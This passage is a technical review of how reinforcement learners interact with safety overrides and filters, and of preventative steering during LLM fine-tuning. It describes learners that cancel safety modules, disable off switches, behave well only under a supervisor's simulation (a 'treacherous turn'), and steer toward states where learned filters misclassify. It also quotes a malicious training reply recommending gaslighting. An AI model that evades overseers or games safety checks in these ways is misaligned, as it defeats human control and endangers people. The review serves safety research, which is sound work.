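A junction in front of the offset vehicle distinguishes all three behaviours. The module subtracts 2 on the main road and doesn't act on a side road, but taking the detour reduces the reward by 1. Later rewards are discounted only slightly.

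| Learner | Road chosen | Command | Speed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Main | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Side | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Evolution strategy | Main | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Q-learning values the main road at 0, the reward for driving it at a speed of 5. Empirical Sarsa values it at −4, because it would command 5 there and the car would drive at 3. This estimate leaves out the option of commanding 7, so Empirical Sarsa rates the detour higher. The evolution strategy learns to command 7, so it does not need the detour.

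Langlois and Everitt name the two ways a learner can get around an override. A learner has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it gains by changing its own policy so that the override interferes less. Examples are commanding 7 and shaping a network to look harmless to an inspector. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it gains by steering toward states where the override constrains it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. The evolution strategy has both incentives, empirical Sarsa has only the second, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

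Ignoring the override usually reduces reward, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) also notes in a later causal analysis of the same process. Q-learning loses four points on the main road because it leaves the module in force.

Empirical Sarsa may also fail to settle on any policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 ends the run with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the learner choose again. The override turns action 3 into action 2, but only if the learner is certain to choose action 3. Without the override, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the learner should always choose it. But once the learner always chooses action 3, the override starts and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8, which is less than the 2 from action 1, so no policy is consistent with the action values it produces.

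### Behaving well only in simulation

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a game called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time the game sends it to the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, completing earns 0 and exploiting earns 1. In reality, completing earns 2 and exploiting earns 3. The learner can also abort, for a reward of −3.

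Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort in reality. Each learner trained for 10 million steps, and Langlois and Everitt repeated the training 100 times. Every run of a given learner ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game, without random exploration:

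| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy of choosing reality and always completing the task would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa began with this policy because of the order in which the software broke ties, then learned policies that earned lower rewards.

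The evolution strategy produced the most worrying result. Its policy completes the task in simulation, losing a point for doing so, and the supervisor then lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well under observation until it can act freely. The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the others to find this policy, but it used only the total reward of each policy it tried.

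They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the preferable learners here, even though these two earn the least reward. Both keep trying to exploit the flaw in plain view of the supervisor, so the designers can see that the reward needs fixing. Likewise, if the vehicle's learner keeps commanding 5, the log fills with corrections, and an engineer can tell from them that the reward favours speeding.

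### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt also trained the four learners in two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. One is the grid with an off switch and a button that disables the switch. In the other, the agent walks toward a gold coin and can drink a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones. In their smaller version of this grid, the random actions also tend to lead away from the gold.

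| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No learner gets both right. A learner that records executed actions treats a random step after the whisky the same way as a supervisor's intervention. Q-learning therefore rates drinking the whisky and then walking straight to the gold as the best plan, which it would be if the learner's proposals were still carried out. A learner that ignores its safety module's overrides will, for the same reason, ignore any damage to the robot that works like an override, such as brake failure.

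Designers can handle both cases by recording the executed action when the off switch intervenes and the proposed action after the whisky. Q-learning then treats the drunken steps as part of the environment and learns to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight doesn't meet this condition, because it reacts to what the policy would do in other states.

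The original experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* show that the outcome can depend on which action the software records. Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, was indifferent to the off switch, as the theory predicts. But the researchers first had to change their code to record the action the switch had forced ("up") instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left"). A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the switch.

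They also turned off *multi-step returns*, a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards of several executed steps before using the learner's estimates. Overrides during those steps therefore affect the result. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. That was an improvement in this environment, but the same setting could let a learner take account of a safety module that its designers wanted it to ignore.

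### Safe interruptibility

The idea that some learners ignore overrides predates this theory. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although the designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data would probably introduce its own bias.

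Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary policy imposed on the robot, not as an event in its surroundings. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions during training, its own policy approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the executed next action, does not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses a next action drawn from the learner's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does.

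Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm pursues in the long run is a better guide to how it responds to overrides than the division between off-policy and on-policy algorithms. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that some other policy chose, while *on-policy* algorithms learn from their own current behaviour. One might expect only on-policy algorithms to adapt to overrides, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them.

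Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's result for reward maximisation shows that such methods aren't safely interruptible by default. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the same question for several agents that learn together.

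The definition of safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is right and that the interruptions distort learning. The reverse is true for the offset vehicle, where the reward favours a speed that the designers consider unsafe. Safe interruptibility then protects the module from the learner, but it also preserves the learner's preference for a speed of 5.

### Every action must still happen sometimes

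Both sets of proofs require the system to *execute* every action in every state repeatedly, not just the learner to propose it. The offset vehicle meets this condition even if the module never lapses, because a random command of 7 produces a speed of 5. In Simulation-Oversight, the table learners act at random 10% of the time, so a policy that favours exploiting does so in about 93% of the supervisor's simulations. In the other 7%, the supervisor lets the real action through, which is how Q-learning learns that exploiting in reality earns 3.

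A module that completely blocks an action breaks the condition. Under the cap of 3, the car never drives at 4 or more, so Q-learning never updates the entries for those speeds. If every entry starts at 0, the untested speeds keep a higher value than the −4 recorded for a speed of 3, and the learner proposes them forever. If every entry starts at −100, the learner proposes 3. Whether the learner relies on the module or agrees with it therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value. If a neural network replaces the table, the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates to speeds absent from its training data.

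Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting interruptions fail at random, less and less often. Under one of their schedules, the chance of failure on the nth visit to a state can be as high as 1/√n. At that rate, the chance is 1% on the 10,000th visit, after about 200 failures. A smaller constant in the formula reduces the failures in proportion, but the learner then also tries the blocked actions less often. Two hundred failures may be tolerable for a warehouse robot in the rain, but they are not for a module that keeps a car from hitting people, so its designers would have to give up either the proof or full protection during training.

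The software must also be able to observe the executed action. This is easy when the module is a separate program that passes on a changed command, but harder when a worn motor or a human hand changes the action after the software has sent it.

### Policy gradients and actors

Q-learning compares the recorded values of actions and picks the action with the highest value. *Policy-gradient* methods instead increase the probability of actions that led to above-average reward. With these methods, recording the executed action may not protect the module at all.

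Let the vehicle's commands vary at random, with a fixed spread, around an average μ that training adjusts. A standard policy-gradient update changes μ in proportion to the average of

(reward − average reward) × (recorded action − μ)

If the software records commands, this average points toward higher reward, and μ climbs to 7. If it records executed speeds, the second factor is lower by 2 in every trial. But the first factor averages zero, so the extra −2 adds nothing on average, and μ still climbs to 7. Without subtracting the average reward, the −2 would push μ past 7, because this vehicle's rewards are negative.

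The same thing happens when a module multiplies the probabilities in a single choice, such as complying or refusing. The software can compute the update from the learner's own probability of the executed option or from the combined probability. After it subtracts the average reward, both methods give the same update on average, and the learner cancels the module either way.

Langlois and Everitt's theory doesn't cover policy gradients, but they tested one, REINFORCE, on a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override in this game favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than the learners that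 ignored the override. A policy gradient may therefore neither cancel a module neatly nor leave it alone. Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation to future work.

Many robot learners combine both approaches. A *critic* estimates returns, as the table does in Q-learning, and an *actor* adjusts its proposals to raise the critic's estimate. With a residual policy, the programmer must choose which action to give the critic. Early methods gave it only the learned addition, which works if the critic can infer the fixed policy's action from the state. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used fixed policies that choose partly at random, so the same state can lead to different actions. They therefore trained the critic on the executed action, the sum of the fixed policy's action and the learned addition. Combined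 with a rule that focuses exploration where the fixed policy is unsure, this matched or beat the alternatives they tested on simulated tasks such as picking up a can.

Their critic learns from executed actions, as Q-learning does in the case where the offset survives. But their actor maximises the critic's estimate for the sum of its own output and the fixed policy's action. On the offset vehicle, such a critic would learn that a speed of 5 is best, and the actor would learn to output 7, because 7 − 2 = 5. If the programmer left the −2 out of the actor's calculation, the actor would output 5 and the car would drive at 3.

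| Training method for the offset vehicle | Command | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning that records commands | 7 | 5 |
| Q-learning that records executed speeds | 5 | 3 |
| Evolution strategy | 7 | 5 |
| Policy gradient that records commands | 7 | 5 |
| Critic sees executed speeds, actor trained through the sum | 7 | 5 |
| Critic sees executed speeds, actor's calculation omits the module | 5 | 3 |

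Whether the learner can learn to cancel the module depends on whether any part of the training links a change in its proposal to the reward received after the module has acted. Choosing to record the proposal or the executed action for the critic doesn't settle this by itself.

### What current methods record

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record training data when a safety filter may change the learner's actions. The software can store the learner's proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty if the filter intervened, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. They expect proposed actions to suit on-policy algorithms, which assume the data come from the current policy, and executed actions to suit off-policy algorithms.

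The survey lists 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project unsafe actions. Eleven train the learner on its proposed action, six of them with a penalty, and only two train it on the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, add the filter only after training, or have no listing for which action they train on.

In a simulated quadrotor task, Krasowski and colleagues averaged results from five common algorithms, with ten training runs each. Recording proposals with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both with replacement and with projection. Recording executed actions seemed to help only with projection and lowered performance with replacement. All the filtered learners stayed safe whichever action was recorded, because no proposal could bypass the filter. With a module that only subtracts, however, whether the protection survives can depend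 on which action is recorded.

*Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022) describes another kind of record, for a racing car with a supervisor that prevents crashes. When the supervisor intervenes, the software ends the episode and gives the learner a penalty of −1. The learner never sees the result of the supervisor's action, but it learns that interventions are bad. This could teach the learner to agree with the supervisor by driving safely on its own. The method would not work with the offset module, which intervenes on every step and would therefore end every episode immediately.

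Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning mostly use policy gradient methods such as PPO. Like training on example replies, these methods link the learner's parameters to the combined output, so their updates account for the module, unlike those of Q-learning. Developers who wanted updates that don't account for the module would have to design them that way, for example by leaving the module out of the calculation that updates the learner.

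## Filters that replace unsafe actions

Engineers call a module a *filter* if it checks each proposed action and executes a different one when the proposal is unsafe. A speed cap of 3 is an example. Commands of 5, 50 and 500 all make the car drive at 3, whatever the reward is and whichever action the software records. A learner can undo the offset because some command always restores the old speed, but no command does so under the cap.

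### Shields, safety layers and barrier functions

*Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a *shield* as a mechanism that monitors a controller while it runs and overrides its actions when necessary to keep the system within a formal specification, a precisely written rule such as "never enter the junction on red". The idea goes back to programs that monitored other programs and to the supervision of industrial controllers. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) calls a shield *minimally intervening* if it overrides an action only when disturbances could otherwise push the system into a state where the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

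A *barrier function* can supply the limit for a projection such as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. It gives each state a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, required every action to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state), with η between 0 and 1

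With η = 0.3, the system can use up at most 30% of its remaining margin per step. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and h is its distance from the wall in metres. The filter caps the car's speed at 3 metres per step when it is 10 metres away, and at 1.5 metres per step when it is 5 metres away. The car keeps getting closer to the wall but never hits it.

Cheng and colleagues write the executed action as the learner's proposal plus a correction. The correction is added to the proposal, as the offset is, but their filter computes it after receiving the proposal. Ten metres from the wall, the filter adds −2 to a command of 5 and −4 to a command of 7. The substitution proof doesn't apply here because it requires a correction that stays the same when the proposal changes.

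No other choice of proposal cancels the filter either. The filter replaces a proposed action u with P(u), the safe action nearest to u. To cancel it, the learner would need a proposal v for which P(v) is unsafe, but by definition P returns only safe actions. The learner's best possible score is therefore the best that safe actions can earn, which for the capped vehicle is −4 instead of 0.

### Why the learner keeps proposing unsafe actions

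The capped vehicle's reward rises with the command up to 3 and is constant above that. A learner that commands 2.9 and trains with a step size of 0.1 jumps to 3.32 and stays there, because the reward has no gradient at that point. Action aliasing of this kind typically leaves the learner relying on the filter.

Aliasing can also hurt a learner whose reward agrees with the filter. Suppose the reward is −(speed − 2)², which peaks at a safe speed, and the learner starts with a command of 5. Every command above 3 earns −1, so the gradient is again zero. The car keeps driving at 3, although driving at 2 would be safer and earn more reward. If the learner varies its commands at random with a standard deviation of 1, only about 2.3% of them fall below 3, where it can learn that slower is better.

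When an action has several components, the filter usually hides only part of the information. With two components, for example, the safe actions form a region on a plane. If a line runs outward from a point on the region's edge, perpendicular to the edge, the filter replaces every proposal on that line with that point. The learner therefore gets no signal about how far outside the region its proposal is, but it can still learn which way to move along the edge. At a corner, the filter replaces a whole wedge of proposals with one action, so the learner gets no signal about direction either.

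### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Programmers can treat a filter as part of the training environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the learner trains on its own unfiltered proposals and has to discover the filter's effect from experience. In the second, the critic scores only safe actions, and the training signal passes backward through the filter's projection.

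Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. The same steps occur in both designs: a state leads to a proposed action, the filter maps the proposal to a safe action, and the safe action leads to a reward and a next state. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

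Some algorithms even take identical training steps whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. A2C, the policy-gradient method that learned to disable the off switch in the gridworld, is one of them, because its critic scores states and not actions. The updates differ for TD3, whose policy is deterministic and improves by following the slope of a critic that scores actions. If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat across proposals that the filter replaces with the same action, whereas a filter in the policy removes the slope through the projection itself.

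A real critic is never perfect, and its errors can leave some slope to follow. The projection removes the slope every time. The researchers therefore expected aliasing to do more damage with the filter in the policy, and tested this on four simulated tasks. These are the average returns with TD3, where higher is better:

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, best penalty | Filter in policy | Same, best remedy |
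|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilise a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steer around obstacles to a goal | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Run a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, the results were about as good or better. The last column makes the results look somewhat better than they are, since it shows the best of eight settings, while the penalty column shows the best of four. Putting the filter in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

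### Charging for corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract w × (size of the correction)² from the reward. For the capped vehicle with w = 1, a command of 5 then earns −4 − 4 = −8, while a command of 3 still earns −4. With a step size of 0.1, ten training steps lower the command from 5 to about 3.21, so the policy relies much less on the filter to correct it.

In principle this costs no performance. A learner can always propose the action that the filter would have chosen, which leads to the same behaviour without the penalty. Whether training gets there depends on the task and on w. These are the results for A2C, with corrections and returns averaged over test runs:

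| Task | Corrections, no penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 2 | Return, no penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 170.0 | 1.0 | 38.7 | −177.1 | −32.9 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor | 199.9 | 161.6 | 80.2 | −66.1 | −50.5 | −51.5 |
| Building energy | 17.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.4 |
| Obstacles | 56.9 | 66.4 | 100.0 | −19.5 | −22.0 | −56.1 |

On the obstacle task, a heavier penalty led to more corrections, although it was meant to reduce them, and to a much lower return. At least one obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe route runs close to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task and to A2C's already good performance without a penalty. A penalty can also lower the return of a policy that needs almost no corrections. TD3's pendulum policy was already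 in this position without a penalty, and adding one with w = 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

When the filter is part of the policy, penalising the reward doesn't help, because the projection still removes the slope. Earlier work added the distance between the proposal and the safe action directly to the training error, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections and can pull proposals into the interior. This helped on the three tasks where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide, but the simpler distance term did better on the obstacle task.

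### A drone that proposes infeasible actions

A filter doesn't need a competent learner to work. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated drone that flies through narrow mazes. Ten times a second, a small network proposes an acceleration based on laser range readings, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint. A map and the measured position and velocity determine an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone in free space. The safety layer starts at the ellipse's centre and moves toward the proposal in ten steps. The researchers prove that every step ends inside the ellipse, so stopping early leaves the result farther from the proposal but still safe.

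Before training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. No flight with the layer hit a wall, but none reached the goal either. The researchers then updated partly trained policies during flight, on two layouts the policies had never seen. About two thirds of the proposed accelerations were infeasible, yet every acceleration the drone carried out satisfied the constraint, up to rounding error. Without the layer, policies hit walls in nearly all of these flights.

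Even a policy trained on the full set of about 83,000 examples needed corrections for around two fifths of its proposals, but these typically lay just outside the ellipse, at a median of 1.02 times the distance from its centre to its edge. The ellipse is also conservative, so a proposal outside it wouldn't necessarily lead to a crash.

To see how far the policies relied on the layer, the researchers bypassed it:

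| Training examples | Layer on: reached goal, hit wall | Layer bypassed: reached goal, hit wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102, 0 | 78, 6 |
| 20,000 | 90, 0 | 54, 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96, 0 | 72, 0 |

Each cell covers 108 flights, and the remaining flights ran out of time. All six crashes happened at the same bend, with policies from one training seed. The policies depended on the layer more for reaching the goal than for avoiding walls. A high rate of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the learner would be on its own.

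The drone's policy learned by copying an expert planner that stayed inside the ellipse, so its training gave it no incentive to fly toward the walls. Findeisen and colleagues therefore show that their layer can handle a policy that makes mistakes. Their evidence that it can also handle a policy that gains by breaking the constraint is a proof that holds for any proposed action. They also ran into the aliasing problem, so part of their training error compares the raw proposal directly with the expert's action. This gives the network a signal even where little or no gradient passes through the layer.

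### When takeovers disrupt learning

Some filters hand control to a fallback controller instead of looking for the nearest safe action. Cao and colleagues studied how such takeovers affect training, using the cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller always steered the cart to the centre of the track. The learner's target was either the centre or a point 0.1 or 0.2 metres away.

With the target at the centre, the fallback controller took over less often as the learner improved. With the other targets, takeovers also became rarer at first, but the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's errors rose sharply. When the researchers blended the two controllers gradually, the fallback controller's share kept falling for all three targets. They suggest that the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the system never carries out, and that its poor estimates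 then mislead the learner.

The errors and the stalled learning appeared together in the experiment, but it doesn't show which caused which. It also covers only one simple task. In the researchers' wider comparison, abrupt takeovers did far worse than gradual blending on the quadrotor, with an average return of 17.5 compared with 740.8, but slightly better on the blood-sugar task, with −124.0 compared with −131.2. Frequent takeovers can evidently stall a learner, especially when its goal conflicts with the fallback controller's, and a stalled learner keeps relying on the filter.

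### Training the learner on the filter's corrections

Every correction also shows what the learner should have proposed, and several methods use corrections as training data. After each round of training, Cheng and colleagues fit a second network to the sum of all past corrections and add its output to the learner's. If the vehicle's learner commands 5 and the filter adds −2, the next round starts from a proposal of 5 − 2 = 3, which the filter leaves unchanged.

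One simulation used a pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, and a model that overstated its mass and length by 40% each. Under the first policy, the pendulum leaned at the edge of the safe region and only the filter kept it from leaving, but by the last policy the filter's correction was zero. In a second simulation, the system drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least two metres from the cars next to it. The system never broke that limit, whereas almost every trial without a filter ended in a collision, even late in training.

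The stored corrections are added to the learner's output, so the learner could learn to cancel them if the reward favoured it. The pendulum task gave it no incentive to do so, because the reward also favours standing upright. If the learner did cancel them, the filter, which still acts after the second network, would start correcting again.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained policy whose original training data and reward are no longer available. The method runs the policy with a safety controller, records the actions the pair executes, and fine-tunes the policy to copy them. It repeats this until the controller never intervenes in a batch of runs.

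Copying every intervention can make the policy needlessly slow or jerky. The researchers derive an upper bound on the lost performance, and this bound grows with the square of the run's length when interventions are frequent. A second version of the method therefore adjusts the recorded runs before training on them, so that they stay safe while departing as little as possible from what the original policy would have done.

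Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but exceeded the speed limit they had set for the summit. Simple copying met the limit and took 89.3 steps. The second version met it in 84.9 steps, and the safety controller never intervened. The researchers treat a batch without interventions as strong evidence of safety, but it isn't proof, because an untested starting point might still cause an intervention.

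Recent methods aim for more than a batch with no safety violations. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses formal verification to build a controller that overrides the learned policy only in a finite, predetermined set of regions. This controller needs no backup while it runs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a system once for each new obstacle and compares this with a shield that steps in at every encounter. Over 200 runs per configuration, the repaired systems always succeeded, while the shield succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs in two of the configurations. In the configuration with the 97% rate, repair took 96 seconds in total and the shield took 573.

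A policy's agreement with its filter can lapse if training continues. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this in the Atari game Pong, where a module blocked every move into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen and gave the agent a large penalty for trying. The agent mastered the game but still attempted a forbidden move about once every 80 episodes. When the researchers stopped training and had the agent always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. While training continued, the probability of a forbidden move fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, because once the agent avoids the zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and further training gradually erases what it had learned.

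### When the filter is wrong

In Pong, the filter blocked every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering it. The same approach failed in Road Runner, a game in which the player controls a bird fleeing a coyote. The researchers wanted an agent that never died on the first level. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves. The researchers then trained an image classifier on 20,000 frames from that period to take over the blocking.

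Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until the agent found another way after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier let the fatal moves through, presumably because its training data included few frames like these. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without any filter.

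The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the classifier's training frames, then trained it again. The average death rate fell by 95%, from one death in 500 frames to one in 10,000, but the agent still died on the first level. Without a filter, the rate was one death in 200 frames.

Modern classifiers are much better than those of 2017, but higher average accuracy doesn't remove the problem. A filter restricts the learner to the actions it accepts, which are the safe ones plus any unsafe ones it misclassifies as safe. If even one misclassified action earns more reward than every safe one, the best policy uses it whenever it can. A filter that is wrong about one random proposal in a thousand could end up wrong about almost every proposal once the learner has found that action. The learner also gains by steering toward states where the filter makes mistakes, which is the adversarial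 state incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe.

A learned filter needs examples of unsafe actions, which become scarcer as the agent learns to avoid them. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and one frame in 166 showed an attempted violation, so collecting 120 violations took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 showed a violation, and collecting 120 would have taken about 110 days.

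### What a guarantee assumes

If a filter's model of the system is right, its measurements are accurate and its safe set has the required properties, then no action the learner proposes can lead to an unsafe state, however bad or adversarial the learner is. If any of these conditions fails, the system may still reach an unsafe state.

Cheng and colleagues estimate their model's errors from data and allow for them in the barrier condition, so their guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability has to cover the whole run. If it applied to each step separately, and errors at different steps were independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error would be only 0.6%. They also assume that a valid safe set is already available, although such a set is hard to compute. If the motors are too weak to keep the system inside it, the filter can only keep the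 violation small.

The maze drone's guarantee applies only when there are no disturbances. When Findeisen and colleagues added wind gusts, some flights left the planned region even though every acceleration was feasible. A filter whose assumptions all held would have no violations, but the barrier-function filter that Cao and colleagues used as a baseline broke the constraints on all four of their tasks, averaging 17,502 violations for the walking robot.

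A filter acts on the state its sensors measure. If the capped vehicle's speedometer reads 10% too low, a car measured at 3 is driving at 3.33. The maze drone needs a map as well as its position and velocity, and its ellipses don't account for a wall missing from the map. A safety margin can easily allow for constant errors like these. Errors that depend on the situation are more dangerous, because the learner may learn which situations let it go faster.

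Zhou and colleagues require only that the system can avoid unsafe states for the next T steps, so the strength of the guarantee depends on T. For example, a car is 11 metres from a wall, is moving 5 metres per step, and can make each move at most 1 metre shorter than the last. A filter that checks one step ahead lets the car move 5 metres and then 4, which leaves it 2 metres from the wall. The car must then move at least 3 metres, so it crashes, even though each move the filter accepted looked safe at the time. A filter that checks three steps ahead rejects the first 5-metre move. The car instead moves 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres and stops a metre from the wall.

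Many filters avoid this problem by using an *invariant* safe set, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The filter then only needs to check one step ahead, however long the run, provided the model stays accurate.

A fixed filter relies on a fixed model of the system, which may become inaccurate as the system changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) addresses a shield whose assumed mass and force limits no longer match the machine. The method first updates those values in the shield, then adapts the policy to the new shield by either fine-tuning it for 200,000 steps or retraining it from scratch for 2 million.

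## Steering vectors switched on during fine-tuning

A filter checks the learner's output, whereas a steering vector acts inside the network, between trainable layers. Some developers switch on a vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model because they expect training to shift the model in the opposite direction.

The method is *preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues used in 2025 and Grant and colleagues study in detail. Suppose a company has to fine-tune a model on data that may contain malicious replies. It finds a vector that makes the model more malicious, adds this vector throughout fine-tuning, and removes it before anyone uses the model. The vehicle example shows how adding malice during fine-tuning can prevent it afterwards.

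Suppose the learner starts with a safe command u of 3, and every training example shows a car driving at 5. The engineers add a boost m during training only, so the loss is (u + m − 5)². With a boost of 2, the car already drives at 5, so there is no error to correct and the command stays at 3. Once the engineers remove the boost, the car drives at 3.

| Boost during training | Final command, starting from 3 | Final command, starting from 5 |
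|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The final command is always 5 − m, regardless of where the learner started. A boost of 4 is more than the learner needs to match the examples, so it usefully learns to cancel the excess and ends up slower than it began.

### What training did with an "evil" vector

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues train only LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's original weights and the steering vector stay frozen. The training data are 4,681 conversations with malicious replies. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating the person.

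The researchers made the vector from the model's activations as it answered a set of questions, once under instructions to be evil and once as a helpful assistant. They multiplied the vector by 2 and added it to the output of the 20th of the model's 28 layers at every token, then removed it after three passes through the data.

They then asked the model 20 open-ended questions, ten times each, and had another language model score the replies for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 91.7, while fine-tuning with the vector at a strength of 2 raised it only to 33.3. At a strength of 9, the score was 2.8.

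The vector reversed the pressure from training, as a boost of 4 does for the vehicle. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between the evil vector and the direction in which training pushed the activations was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it, so training pushed toward evil in the first case and away from it in the second. Both numbers are small because an activation has thousands of components, and most of the change from a training step has little to do with any single direction.

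To check these figures, the researchers took a single training step on each of 100 examples, once with the vector on and once with it off, and then measured the activations with the vector off. At layer 20, the change in activations pointed less toward evil for all 100 examples when the vector had been on during the step.

The push away from evil weakened as the model adjusted. With the vector on, the cosine moved from −0.0226 at the start of training to −0.0040 at the end. The model's own activations levelled off at 7.0 below the original model's, much as the offset vehicle's command settles.

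At least part of this adjustment is cancellation rather than desensitisation. The first 20 layers never process the vector, so adapters there can only change the activations it is added to. Adapters in the last eight layers could also make the model respond less to the vector, which a measurement at layer 20 would not detect.

The final score depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on the model's starting score. At strength 2, a model that the researchers had already made evil finished at about 30, and one that started harmless finished at 33.3. At every strength tested from both starting points, the number of points the vector removed from an existing trait was within 2.8 of the number it prevented in a new one. The formula 5 − m predicts this match.

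The formula also suggests that later training without the boost would push harder on a car that has learned to command 1 than on one that commands 3, because the first is further from the examples. The language model showed the same pattern. With the vector off, the push toward evil grew from 0.0122 before training to 0.0308 after it. This is a weakness, because the trait would probably return if someone later fine-tuned the model on similar data without the vector.

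The amount of steering a model can offset is also limited. At strengths of 100 and above, training drove the activations far outside their normal range, and the model produced only gibberish.

### Where cancellation falls short as an explanation

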